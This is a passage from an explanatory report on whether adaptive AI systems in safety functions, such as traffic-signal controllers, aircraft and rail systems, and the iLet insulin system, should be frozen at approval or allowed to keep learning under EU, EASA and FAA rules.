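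Exploration raises a separate problem under the EU AI Act, which generally requires informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of a high-risk system before its release. The Act does not make clear whether driving through a junction counts as taking part, and a city could not realistically ask every driver for consent. Learning in a simulator avoids this problem.

An equivalent system that learned in use would not fit EASA's guidance, and rail standards would discourage it for a safety function. An aviation or rail developer could submit each monthly version for approval as a separate frozen product, but would then have to produce the supporting evidence 12 times a year. The aviation developer would still lack specific guidance on how to do this, because EASA has deferred reinforcement learning.

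### Whether to require frozen policies

Supporters of frozen policies argue that an approval is meaningful only if the approved software is the software in use. EASA's guidance takes this position. A frozen policy also makes accidents easier to investigate, because engineers can replay the sensor readings and reproduce the decision. With an online learner, they also need the exact version that was running, and the fault may have come from data collected weeks earlier. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" from "learning" systems because a system that keeps changing needs assurance throughout its life.

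Opponents argue that a frozen policy can become unsafe when conditions change, and that repeated approvals delay corrections. US and EU lawmakers partly accepted this argument when they allowed planned updates without a new approval each time.

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast a system has to learn. A frozen traffic policy still responds to a crash or a sudden queue, because it observes current traffic and chooses accordingly. It needs retraining only when the best response to those observations changes, for example after a new road opens. Such changes usually take weeks or months, which leaves time to test a new frozen version. In Tennessee, shadow running takes about a month per release. For traffic signals, updating without shadow running therefore seems to offer little benefit compared with the risk.

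The case for freezing software at release is weaker when patients differ in ways it can learn only by treating them. A ban on all adaptation after release would have excluded the iLet, an insulin system that adjusts its dosing to each user separately. But when a citywide signal policy retrains on everyone's data, one faulty update could affect all 100 junctions at once.
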